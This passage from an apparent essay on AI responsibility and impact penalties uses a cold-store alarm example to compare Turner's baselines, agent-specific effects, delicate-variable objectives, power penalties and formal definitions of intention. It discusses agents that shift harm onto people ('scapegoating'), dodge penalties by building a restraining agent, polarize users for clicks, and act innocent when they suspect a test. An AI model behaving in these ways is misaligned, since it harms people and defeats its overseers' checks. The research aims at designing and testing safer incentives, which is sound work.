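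We cannot tell from the ratings who ought to pay. An AI rated 80 as a cause has no money to pay with, and a court that followed the ratings might halve a user's share because a lawyer described the system as two components instead of one. The ratings are also a poor guide for setting training penalties, which should depend on how they will change the agent's behaviour.

The closest match to the cold store case is the version in which an AI gives full instructions and a human carries them out. In that version, people rated the human at 84.4 and the AI at 56.3. But that human knowingly committed a crime, unlike a manager who silences an alarm on bad advice. None of the studies tested how people judge someone who mistakenly trusted an AI.

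## Impact penalties and other agents' choices

The designer of a training penalty has to decide in advance, with a formula, whether to penalize an agent for what people do in response to it, whereas a court can hear evidence about why the manager silenced the alarm.

Alex Turner, who later developed attainable utility preservation, worked on this problem in 2018. Turner had designed a penalty for any kind of change not on a list of permitted ones. The penalty applied no matter who made the change, so an agent penalized for every broken vase gained by stopping other people from breaking vases. In the extreme, it would gain by taking precautions everywhere it could reach. This incentive to stop other people and processes from changing anything is called *clinginess*.

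### Turner's three comparisons

Turner tried to isolate the effects for which the agent was responsible by comparing its plan with doing nothing. Let $\pi_M$ be the machine's plan and $\pi_H$ a person's way of behaving, and let $\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)$ be the set of side effects, immediate and later, if both go ahead. The simplest comparison charges the machine for

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)-\text{effects}(\pi_H,\varnothing),$$

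which means everything that happens under the plan but would not happen if the machine did nothing ($\varnothing$). For a single choice between two buttons, this gives the right answer. But when people can respond, they behave differently in the do-nothing world, and the machine pays for the difference. Suppose the cold store's agent circulates an accurate stock list, and the staff rearrange the shelves, cancel an order and throw out old boxes. None of this would have happened without the list, so the agent would do better to write one that nobody acts on.

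Turner therefore had people react in the imagined world as if the machine had carried out its plan, although there it does nothing:

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\ \pi_M)-\text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\ \varnothing).$$

The bar means the person behaves as though they had seen the machine follow $\pi_M$. This works as long as the machine doesn't change what people can do. In Turner's counterexample, the machine pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it, which they could not have done before the push. In the imagined world, the person makes the same attempt but misses, because the vase was never pushed. The vase survives there, so the machine is penalized for the person's decision to break it.

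A step-by-step comparison avoids this. For each step of the plan, Turner runs two simulations. In one, the machine carries out the plan through that step and then stops. In the other, it stops just before that step. People have made the same choices in both, and neither simulation includes what they decide later. Turner penalizes the machine for effects that appear only when it takes the step. By the time the person breaks the vase, both simulations include the push, so the machine receives no penalty.

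Stopping a plan halfway can also cause harm that the rest of the plan would have prevented. A machine that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it breaks nothing, but if a simulation stops the plan after the push, the vase breaks. Turner therefore counts only effects that also occur, at the same moment, when the machine carries out the whole plan.

Suppose the power fails one night in the cold store and stock worth 100,000 spoils. Without the agent's involvement, the manager would have left the alarm on. The table shows the agent's penalty if it advises the manager, if it only unlocks the control panel that the manager then uses, and if it silences the alarm itself.

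| What the agent did | Simple comparison with inaction | People react as if the agent had acted | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised the manager to silence the alarm | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocked the panel for the manager | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Silenced the alarm itself | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Turner proposes imagining a world where the agent stays silent but the manager reacts as if it had given its advice. The manager then silences the alarm and the medicine spoils in both the real and imagined worlds, so there is no difference to penalize. In the panel case, as in the vase case, the agent is still penalized, because the panel is locked in the imagined world and the manager can't silence the alarm. Turner removes this penalty by comparing the worlds one step at a time.

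### Clinginess or scapegoating

The zeros in the table solve clinginess, since the agent is no longer penalized for what the manager does. They also give the agent an incentive to bring about effects through other people, which is called *scapegoating*. An agent trained with either of the last two comparisons would learn not to touch the alarm, but it would incur no penalty for talking someone else into silencing it.

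Turner described this as a trade-off between assuming that people are autonomous and assuming that the agent is responsible for their reactions. A designer could avoid the trade-off by penalizing the agent only for improper influence. But Turner asked how a measure without value judgments could distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that merely does something before a person decides to break a vase. Turner doubted that there was a concise solution.

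The four versions of the manager example show why. Under the simple comparison, the agent's expected penalty is 1,500 when it explains the danger honestly and 9,000 when the manager must obey or be dismissed. These penalties differ only because managers comply more often in the second case. An honest argument that persuaded 95% of them would also bring a penalty of 9,000. Under the other two comparisons, the agent receives no penalty for the honest explanation, the lie, the order or the bribe. Courts can distinguish these cases because they have rules about free and informed choice, which rest on the kind of judgment Turner hoped to avoid.

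In the discussion that followed, Krakovna, who was developing relative reachability at the time, objected that letting agents work through people could be very bad. She was less sure that the alternative had to be clinginess, because keeping people from doing anything is itself a large effect. She thought a penalty that included human reactions might teach the agent to avoid undue influence. Turner replied that it was hard to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset its own work. Krakovna saw a different trade-off, in which the simple comparison discourages manipulation but can reward offsetting, and the step-by-step comparison does the opposite. She wondered whether some combination of the two could avoid both problems.

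Krakovna also worried about delayed effects, as with the vase on the conveyor belt, but Turner's simulations already ran long enough to include them. Her other suggestion was to treat any process that reacts to the agent the same way as people, which would make scapegoating easier. If the cold store had a program that silenced alarms whenever the agent recommended it, the agent could shift responsibility to the program as well as to the manager.

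Turner pointed out another weakness in the simple comparison. If an agent did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another one. Suppose the company would have replaced a silent agent with one that gave the same advice. The expected loss without the original agent would then be 6,000 instead of 500, so the original agent would receive no penalty for its advice.

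A stepwise inaction baseline with a simulated future, unlike Turner's step-by-step comparison, lets the simulated people react, so the agent is penalized for its advice when it gives it. The agent then has no reason to obstruct the manager, but it has a reason to choose actions that people will react to less. Krakovna considered this incentive desirable, since the same property discourages scapegoating. Turner agreed that a reasonable person would use this incentive well, but feared that an agent would restrict people's reactions as tightly as it could before acting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses a stepwise baseline, partly because it avoids penalizing an agent repeatedly for one action.

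Turner guessed that any better formula would either limit what the agent knows in the imagined world or use something like the Shapley value, which credits each party with the average amount it contributes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the second approach. To measure what a group contributes to a bad outcome, it assumes that everyone outside the group does their best to prevent it.

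### Measuring what passes through other agents

Turner's comparisons rest on an assumption about whether a person's reaction counts. Researchers can use a causal model to measure how much of an effect depends on that reaction. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI system recommends treatments over several rounds, and a clinician can override each recommendation. Suppose the patient dies, and a simulation shows that a different recommendation would probably have saved them. The other treatment might have been better, or recommending it might have prompted the clinician to step in.

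To separate these explanations, they compare three worlds. One is what actually happened. In another, the AI makes the alternative recommendation and everything follows from that. In the third, the AI's recommendation is the actual one, but a chosen set of agents $N$ later act as they would have acted after the alternative, while all others act as they actually did. The *agent-specific effect* is the difference between the third world and the actual one:

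$$\text{ASE}^{N}=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{\text{third world}}\mid\tau\big]-Y_{\text{actual}}.$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome and $\tau$ is the full record of what happened.

In the cold store, let $Y$ be 1 if the medicine survives and 0 if it spoils, and let the alternative be to give no advice. In the third world, the agent still gives the advice, but the manager behaves as if the agent hadn't. On a night when the stock has spoiled, the chance that the manager would have left the alarm on in that world is about 0.92. The manager-specific effect is therefore 0.92, the same as the total effect of withholding the advice. Turner's comparison with fixed reactions gives an effect of 0 because it holds the manager's behaviour constant.

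An older tool, the path-specific effect, measures influence along chosen arrows in a causal diagram instead of through chosen agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues show how it can go wrong using the example of a clinician who ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is critical. One natural choice of arrows always gives an effect of zero through this clinician, because it blocks the influence of the patient's later condition. Allowing that influence can produce the opposite mistake, a positive effect through a clinician who never intervenes.

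In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues then divide an action's total effect in two. Write $Y(a,r)$ for the expected outcome when the action is $a$ and all agents' later choices are those that would have followed action $r$. If $a$ is the actual action and $a'$ the alternative, then

$$\underbrace{Y(a',a')-Y(a,a)}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{Y(a,a')-Y(a,a)}_{\text{through agents' later choices}}+\underbrace{Y(a',a')-Y(a,a')}_{\text{through the environment}}.$$

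In their theorem, the last part appears as a subtracted term, the "reverse state-specific effect", which is the same quantity with its sign changed. The proof is that $Y(a,a')$ cancels, because it appears in the formula once with a plus and once with a minus.

In the sepsis example, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment eventually fails. If the clinician had given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. About 0.374 of this (45.6%) comes from how the AI and the clinician would have behaved afterwards, and the other 0.446 (54.4%) comes from the direct influence on the patient's condition. When the 45.6% is divided between the AI and the clinician using the Shapley value, the AI's later responses account for the larger part.

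These figures could affect how much blame someone receives. A clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI might be expected to know what vasopressors do, but not how the AI would respond to them. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that this clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it. This applies a foreseeability rule to each route separately, which seems a better use of the figures than excusing everything that passes through another agent.

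The split depends on an arbitrary order. Suppose again that the cold store's agent unlocks the control panel and the manager uses it to silence the alarm. The medicine would have survived if the panel had stayed locked, whatever the manager tried, or if the panel had been unlocked but the manager had acted as if it were locked. The formula changes people's choices before it changes the environment, so it counts the whole effect as passing through the manager. Changing the environment first would give an equally valid sum, but the whole effect would then pass through the panel.

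The measured route of an effect can also reveal little about how much discretion a person used. In the sepsis simulation, the AI's treatment goes ahead unless the clinician intervenes, so the effect through the clinician falls to zero when the clinician trusts the AI completely. In the cold store, nothing happens unless the manager acts, so the entire effect passes through a manager who always obeys. If a designer penalized an agent only for the part of its effect that bypassed other people, the agent would be penalized in the hospital but not in the cold store, even though the clinician and the manager are equally passive.

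Even so, the experiments show that the route an effect takes is often worth measuring. Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at failed treatments and selected the alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. With the clinician's trust set at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly 40% of the AI's selected actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. Someone who saw only the total effect would have mistaken many of these actions for better treatments.

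### What the measurement assumes

Nobody can observe the third world. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that when the outcome comes more than one step after the action, neither observational nor experimental data determine even the average agent-specific effect. They therefore add two assumptions. The first is that the chance factors behind different variables are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. The second, *noise monotonicity*, is that each variable's values can be ordered so that a higher draw of chance never produces a lower value, whatever the circumstances.

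The manager's choice can be modeled with a number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With the advice, the manager silences the alarm if $u$ is above 0.4, and without it only if $u$ is above 0.95. Any manager who would silence the alarm without the advice would therefore also silence it with the advice, so noise monotonicity gives the same 0.92 as Tian and Pearl's monotonicity assumption.

The observed frequencies can't show that the assumption is false, because there is a noise-monotonic model that fits any set of them. In a test where the researchers knew the true causal model, choosing the wrong order for the values often made the estimates much less accurate. An investigator who used these percentages to assign blame would have to justify the order on other grounds.

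### Removing the reward for influence

A designer can stop an agent from gaining by harm that passes through people, instead of measuring that harm. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use *delicate* for parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate manipulation, such as political beliefs. Few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its recommendation system should encourage, but most would agree that the system shouldn't gain by changing them.

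Let $Z$ be the delicate variable and $\bar a$ a default action. The agent receives the reward it would have earned if it had acted as it did but $Z$ had developed as it would have after $\bar a$:

$$U_{\text{path}}(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward}\mid \text{do } a,\ Z=Z_{\bar a}\big].$$

Changing $Z$ no longer affects this reward, so the agent has no incentive to change it as a means to something else. Farquhar and colleagues prove this by removing the arrows into $Z$ from the causal diagram and showing that no path then leads from the action through $Z$ to the reward.

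One example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and collects the 10 points. If the person's position is treated as a delicate variable, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate variable but doesn't cause them on purpose.

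Farquhar and colleagues leave other people's reactions out when counting benefit, whereas Turner left them out when counting harm, which let the agent benefit from them without penalty. Suppose silencing the alarm would save the company 300 in false alarms, and a designer makes the manager's decision delicate. The agent then earns only what it would have earned if the manager had received no advice. It gains nothing by persuading the manager, or by lying, threatening or offering money.

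The agent also gains nothing by recommending the phone alarm, or any other good advice the manager has to act on. This removes most of the reason for having an agent whose job is to advise. A designer could choose a narrower variable, such as what the manager believes about backup alarms. The agent would then have no reason to make up an alarm in the engineer's office, but also no reason to correct a manager who wrongly believed there was one. Choosing the variable requires judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, so Turner's doubt still applies.

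The method removes the agent's incentive to influence a delicate variable, but it doesn't prevent the influence. Suppose the agent shortens its nightly report to save time, cutting a warning about the freezer, and the manager then decides the alarm is unnecessary. The time saved doesn't depend on the manager's decision, so the agent still has a reason to cut the warning. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They have no general way to prove stability.

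In an experiment with a simulated recommendation system, treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the change in those preferences without much loss of accuracy. The preferences still changed because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

The designer also needs a way to estimate the imagined development of $Z$. Experiments alone can establish this only for effects one step ahead. The designer can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how $Z$ usually changes, or freeze $Z$ at its current value. A poor estimate still removes the incentive, provided it doesn't depend on what the agent does. This makes the method less fragile than a blame percentage, which is only as good as the estimate behind it.

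### Measuring power instead of responsibility

By 2020 Turner had come to think responsibility was "a red herring" in impact measurement. A commenter had asked who was responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl broke a vase, and noted that the answer depended on Carl's age and much else. Turner thought a designer didn't need the answer. On this view, an agent with the wrong goal causes a catastrophe mainly because it gains power over people to pursue that goal. If a penalty prevents the gain in power, nobody has to trace the agent's effects through other people or the weather.

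The penalty Turner proposed measures power by the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. Let $V(s)$ be the most reward the agent could still obtain from state $s$, and let $Q(s,\varnothing)$ be the most it could obtain if it first did nothing for one step. If $s_a$ and $s_\varnothing$ are the states that follow acting and doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)}.$$

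The penalty's numerator is the increase in what the agent can achieve later. It leaves out the reward for the action itself, so the agent can do its job without being penalized. The denominator is what the agent would give up by doing nothing for one step, which keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent becomes more powerful.

In the cold store case, the formula gives the advice a penalty of zero. Silencing the alarm saves money tonight but doesn't make the agent better able to cut costs tomorrow. Even if the spoiled stock reduces what the agent can achieve, the penalty is still zero because the formula counts only increases. It therefore leaves out the 5,500 of added expected loss.

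The formula penalizes some things that count as harmless under Turner's earlier comparisons. If the agent persuades the company to order its night staff to obey, it can achieve more from then on, so it is penalized for the new authority even before it gives an order. This partly separates threats from arguments without a theory of free choice. But if the company issued the order before the agent arrived, the agent gains no power by using it, and it can tell the manager to silence the alarm without penalty.

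Krakovna raised a much more serious case of the same kind. Suppose an AI system in a laboratory designs viruses and accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic. The pandemic wouldn't make the system any better at designing viruses, so the system would incur no penalty for causing it, though it would incur one for reading biology textbooks. Krakovna was not convinced that most catastrophes would come from a search for power, since pandemics and nuclear war don't require anyone to take over the world.

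Turner agreed that this version would do badly at preventing ordinary side effects, and said it was meant for superintelligent agents, for which seizing power might be the main danger. Stuart Armstrong noted that even such an agent could avoid the penalty by building a second agent to restrain it, which would remove the difference between acting and doing nothing. Krakovna later said that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from clarifying concepts, and that she had moved on to other work. A designer who wants to protect the medicine still has to decide whether to penalize the agent for what the manager does.

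## Intended consequences

If the agent gave its advice because it wanted the medicine to spoil, most people would hold it answerable, whatever the manager decided and however unlikely the power failure was. Lawyers have a maxim that intended consequences are never too remote.

Tettenborn (2005), in *Remoteness in Intentional Torts*, cites *Quinn v Leathem* (1901) as a starting point. Union officials wanted to punish Leathem, an Irish butcher who employed non-union men, so they pressed one of his best customers to stop buying his meat. Leathem's loss resulted from the customer's decision, but the House of Lords still held Quinn, one of the officials, liable. One judge said that an intention to injure "disposes of any question of remoteness of damage".

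In cases of deceit, English law goes further by making the liar pay for losses that nobody intended. The leading authority is the House of Lords' *Smith New Court Securities Ltd. v. Citibank N.A.* (1997). A broker's lie about rival bidders led Smith New Court to pay about £23 million for shares in Ferranti. Ferranti then turned out to be the victim of an unconnected fraud, and the shares lost about half their value. The House of Lords awarded Smith New Court more than £10 million, far more than the lie had added to the price.

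Section 33 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* contains both ideas. A person who intentionally causes harm is liable for it even if it was unlikely, so someone who shoots a distant victim is liable even if the bullet would probably have missed. An intentional or reckless wrongdoer is also liable for a wider range of other harms than a careless one. The range depends on how culpable the person was, how serious the intended or threatened harm was, and how far the conduct fell short of proper care. The section's one limit, which resembles Unruh's answer to the paralysis argument, is that the conduct must have increased the risk of the harm. If someone punches a neighbour, and lightning strikes the neighbour on the way to the doctor, the attacker isn't liable for the lightning injury.

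### Why intention might override distance

An agent that acts to bring about a distant result will usually change its plan if the first one stops working, which can make a long chain of events much more reliable. In the earlier ten-event chain, an agent that noticed each failed step and retried it once would raise the chance of success at each step from 0.9 to 0.99, and the chance of reaching the end from 35% to about 90%. The writer of Lewis's letter of recommendation had no such control over the deaths that eventually followed.

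This reason doesn't cover the distant shot, because nobody can steer a bullet after firing it. The computer scientist Hal Ashton gives another reason, summarised in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Ashton argues that if a low chance of success were an excuse, people could attempt any number of speculative crimes without risk.

Intention also distinguishes some cases that were difficult under the earlier tests. An AI that serves apricots for breakfast intends to swing an election if it serves them because it has worked out that they will do so, but not if it serves them because they are ripe. The driver who goes out for milk doesn't intend any of the deaths that follow from the trip over the centuries.

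### Defining an intended outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner begin with the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance and is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would still have planted the bomb if it had no effect on Sibella, but not if it had no effect on Rufus, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

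The simple idea fails if Louis wants both of them dead, and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. He would then go ahead even if the bomb had no effect on Rufus, and equally if it had none on Sibella, so he would seem to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by considering sets of variables. Let $O$ be the variables in question and $O_a$ the values they would take after act $a$. The agent intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$ if there is a set $O'$ containing $O$ such that

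$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid a]\ \le\ \max_{a'\in \text{REF}(a)}\mathbb{E}[u\mid a',\ O'=O'_a],$$

and no smaller part of $O'$ satisfies the same condition. Here $u$ is the agent's utility, a number for how good a result is by its own lights. The right-hand side is what the agent could expect from an alternative act if the variables in $O'$ still came out as they would have after $a$. If the alternative is now at least as good, those variables were the agent's reason for choosing $a$. The requirement that no smaller set will do keeps Sibella out when Louis cares only about Rufus.

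$\text{REF}(a)$ is the set of alternatives used for comparison, and which results count as intended depends on what it contains. For example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents.

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the resulting value. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend that death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count an outcome as intended only if the agent thought it possible and no other possible outcome was better for the agent.

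Ward and colleagues object to that last condition. They describe a recommender whose goal is to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the recommender but one it cannot cause. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep.

Their own definition looks at outcomes in particular *settings*, where a setting is one complete way for chance to turn out. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, or rule for choosing acts, and $\hat\pi$ an alternative. The condition becomes

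$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi\mid W}\big],$$

where the subscript means that the outcomes $Y$ come out as they would under $\pi$, but only in the settings $W$. Nobody must be able to drop anything from $Y$ or $W$ without breaking the condition. A setting in which the user is asleep drops out, because the user would be watching whatever the recommender did.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own causal model. An agent therefore can't intentionally cause something it believes it can't affect. An old example from philosophy shows why the agent's own model matters. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he didn't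 intend to kill him that way.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a related idea that doesn't depend on what a particular agent believes. They draw a *causal influence diagram*, which is a causal model with separate symbols for the agent's decision $D$ and its utility $U$. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

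$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{context}]\ \neq\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \text{context}].$$

$U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if it acted as it does but $X$ turned out as it would have after $d$. The context is what the agent observes before deciding. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from $D$ through $X$ to $U$. A designer can therefore use the diagram to rule out some incentives without knowing any probabilities. The diagram can't show how strong the remaining incentives are.

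### A recommender that changes opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. Suppose the clicks per 100 posts are as follows.

| | Opinions unchanged | Opinions polarized |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced posts | 50 | 75 |
| Polarizing posts | 40 | 70 |

The system would get 50 clicks by showing balanced posts, which don't change the user's opinions, and 70 by showing polarizing posts, which make those opinions more polarized. It therefore chooses the polarizing posts. If it showed those posts but the user's opinions stayed the same, it would get only 40 clicks. Because this differs from 70, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

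Under both definitions, the system also intends to polarize the user. If the user were going to become polarized anyway, balanced posts would bring 75 clicks, and the system would have no reason to prefer polarizing ones.

A small change in the numbers makes the tests give different results. Suppose a polarized user clicks on only 60 balanced posts instead of 75. Polarizing posts are now better even for a user who is already polarized, so guaranteeing the change of opinion no longer removes the reason to show them. Guaranteeing the clicks alone would remove it, so the smallest set no longer includes the opinions. By these definitions, the system no longer intends to polarize anyone, although it still gains 20 clicks only because it polarizes users.

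Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, proposes a second kind of intention that handles this case. The test in the usual definitions is whether an alternative policy would do as well as the chosen one if the agent's effect on a variable were added to it. Carey adds a test of whether the chosen policy would do as badly as the alternative if that effect were removed. Without the change of opinion, polarizing posts bring 40 clicks and balanced posts bring 50, so the system has this "subtractive" intent with either set of numbers.

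Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. The system then compares 50 with 40 and shows balanced posts. The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier posts, for example by using a model trained on users who each saw only one. Farquhar and colleagues later generalised this idea in their work on delicate variables. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that an incentive to control a proxy, a variable that moves closely with the user's opinions, can lead to the same posts.

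### Two agents with the same advice

Two agents each advise the night manager, in the same words, to silence the freezer alarm. The *bill-cutting agent* gets a reward of 300 if the alarm is silent, because false alarms cost the company that much. The *write-off agent* gets 10,000 if the stock spoils, perhaps because its reward includes a commission on replacement orders. The table shows each agent's expected reward.

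| | Bill-cutting agent | Write-off agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the advice | 180 | 600 |
| Says nothing | 15 | 50 |
| Says nothing, but the alarm is silent as often as after the advice | 180 | 600 |
| Says nothing, but the stock spoils as often as after the advice | 15 | 600 |

Both agents intend the manager to silence the alarm, because neither would have a reason to speak if that were going to happen anyway. Only the write-off agent intends the medicine to spoil. The bill-cutting agent would still want to give its advice if the medicine were certain to spoil, because the advice would still save money on false alarms. In the diagrams, an arrow leads from the stock to the reward for the write-off agent but not for the bill-cutting agent. Neither agent intends the power failure, because neither can affect it.

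It may sound odd to say the write-off agent "intends" the stock to spoil, since this happens on only 6% of nights. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that "hopes" is more natural when success is unlikely, as when someone buys a lottery ticket. Section 33 would make a human adviser liable either way. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent doesn't intentionally cause every loss it wants. Stock spoils after the advice on 60 nights in 1,000, and on about 5 of those the manager would have silenced the alarm anyway.

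None of the earlier tests separates these agents, because their advice has the same effects, adds the same 5,500 to the expected loss and passes through the same choice by the manager. A rule that charged agents only for intended harm would separate them, but it would let the bill-cutting agent add 5,500 to the expected loss every night without being charged. In a human version of this problem from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, but Alice has good reason to want him to pay for it.

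Careless harm therefore needs its own rule. For a training penalty, what intention adds to that rule depends on the size of the reward. A penalty of 5,500 for giving the advice is much larger than the 165 that the bill-cutting agent gains from it, or the 550 that the write-off agent gains. But if a write-off were worth 150,000 to the agent, it would gain 8,250 from the advice and would give it despite the penalty. The designer would do better to find out why the agent gains from spoiled stock and change the reward.

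### Means and side effects

The *doctrine of double effect* gives intention a larger role. It permits some acts with bad effects, provided that the good effects outweigh the bad and the agent intends the good ones but doesn't intend the bad ones, either as an end or as a means. Philosophers often discuss it using a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think this is acceptable. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People tend to find pulling the lever less acceptable in this version, where hitting him is the means of saving the others.

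It is hard to say what the person at the lever intends in the loop case. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the person intends to hit him but not to kill him, since his death does nothing to stop the trolley. If the model has only one variable for both, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, as causation does, and suggest a single variable for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

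The write-off agent could have the same excuse. Suppose its reward depends on a temperature log, and the company automatically writes off the stock whenever the log shows that the freezer got too warm. A warm freezer then triggers the write-off and, separately, spoils the medicine. The agent intends the freezer to warm up, but by the formal definitions the spoiled medicine is only a side effect, because the agent would get its reward even if the medicine survived.

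In law, the *Restatement* treats a person as intending a consequence if they act in order to produce it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. But at the time of the advice, the chance of spoiled medicine is only 6%, which is too low to count as substantially certain. In 1993, the Law Commission for England and Wales proposed a definition that fits better. It covers a result that the person knows would ordinarily occur if they achieved their main purpose. If the freezer warms enough to trigger the write-off, the medicine will spoil, so the write-off agent intends it in this sense. The bill-cutting agent doesn't, because if it succeeds in silencing the alarm, the medicine will still survive nine times out of ten.

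Some philosophers doubt that intention affects what anyone may do. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that if a doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that will also hasten death, the same injection doesn't become wrong because the doctor privately wants the patient dead. By this argument, the two agents' advice is equally wrong, and the write-off agent's aim is evidence about the agent rather than the advice. That seems right for a single piece of advice, but the agents' different aims are a strong reason to treat them differently afterwards. If the company installs a backup generator, the bill-cutting agent's advice becomes nearly harmless, but the write-off agent has a reason to look for another way to spoil the stock.

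### Finding out what an agent is aiming at

Since the agents' words are identical, someone investigating the loss would need other evidence. Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the cold store, the company could tell each agent that it has already condemned the stock and will write it off in the morning. The write-off agent would have no further reason to recommend silence, while the bill-cutting agent would still recommend it. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their main definition if the agent always adapts optimally to such changes and departs from its usual policy only for a strict gain.

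They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent that learned to run right seemed to be pursuing the coin. But when researchers put a coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent trained with coins in varied places did pursue the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that GPT-4 gave the first answer partly to get the user to seek help.

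Another result is much harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach the user to make it. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

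The same thing could go wrong in the cold store, where a message about condemned stock might remind the bill-cutting agent that there is medicine in the freezer and lead it to withdraw its advice. It would then look like the write-off agent. A write-off agent that suspected a test could keep recommending silence and look innocent. An investigator would need to vary the wording and compare the agent's responses with its responses to messages that mention the medicine without guaranteeing its loss. Records of how developers trained the agent and what they rewarded may be better evidence than any of these responses.

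### Objective standards for AI systems

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) recommend objective standards, which compare conduct with what the law requires and don't depend on the AI agent's state of mind. Criminal law, copyright and free speech law often make liability depend on what someone intended. Current AI agents don't have intentions in the way that humans do, so these rules might leave nobody liable for what an agent does. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should treat the people who design, deploy and use AI programs as the responsible actors, not the programs themselves.

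One reply to the premise is Ward and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a system's choices depend on outcomes in a certain way, so a system can meet it without a human-like mind. Gervais and Nay (2026) take a similar position in law in *The Phantom Agent*. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They argue that this would serve the practical purposes of legal personhood without making AI systems legal persons.

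An objective standard works well enough for the advice in the cold store, because recommending silence instead of the cheap phone alarm was careless whatever the agent wanted. It is less useful when the advice looks reasonable. If false alarms cost the company 10,000 a night and there were no phone alarm, silencing the alarm would be justified even though it added 5,500 to the expected loss. A court that looked only at the advice would then find no fault with either agent, even though one of them was trying to destroy the stock.

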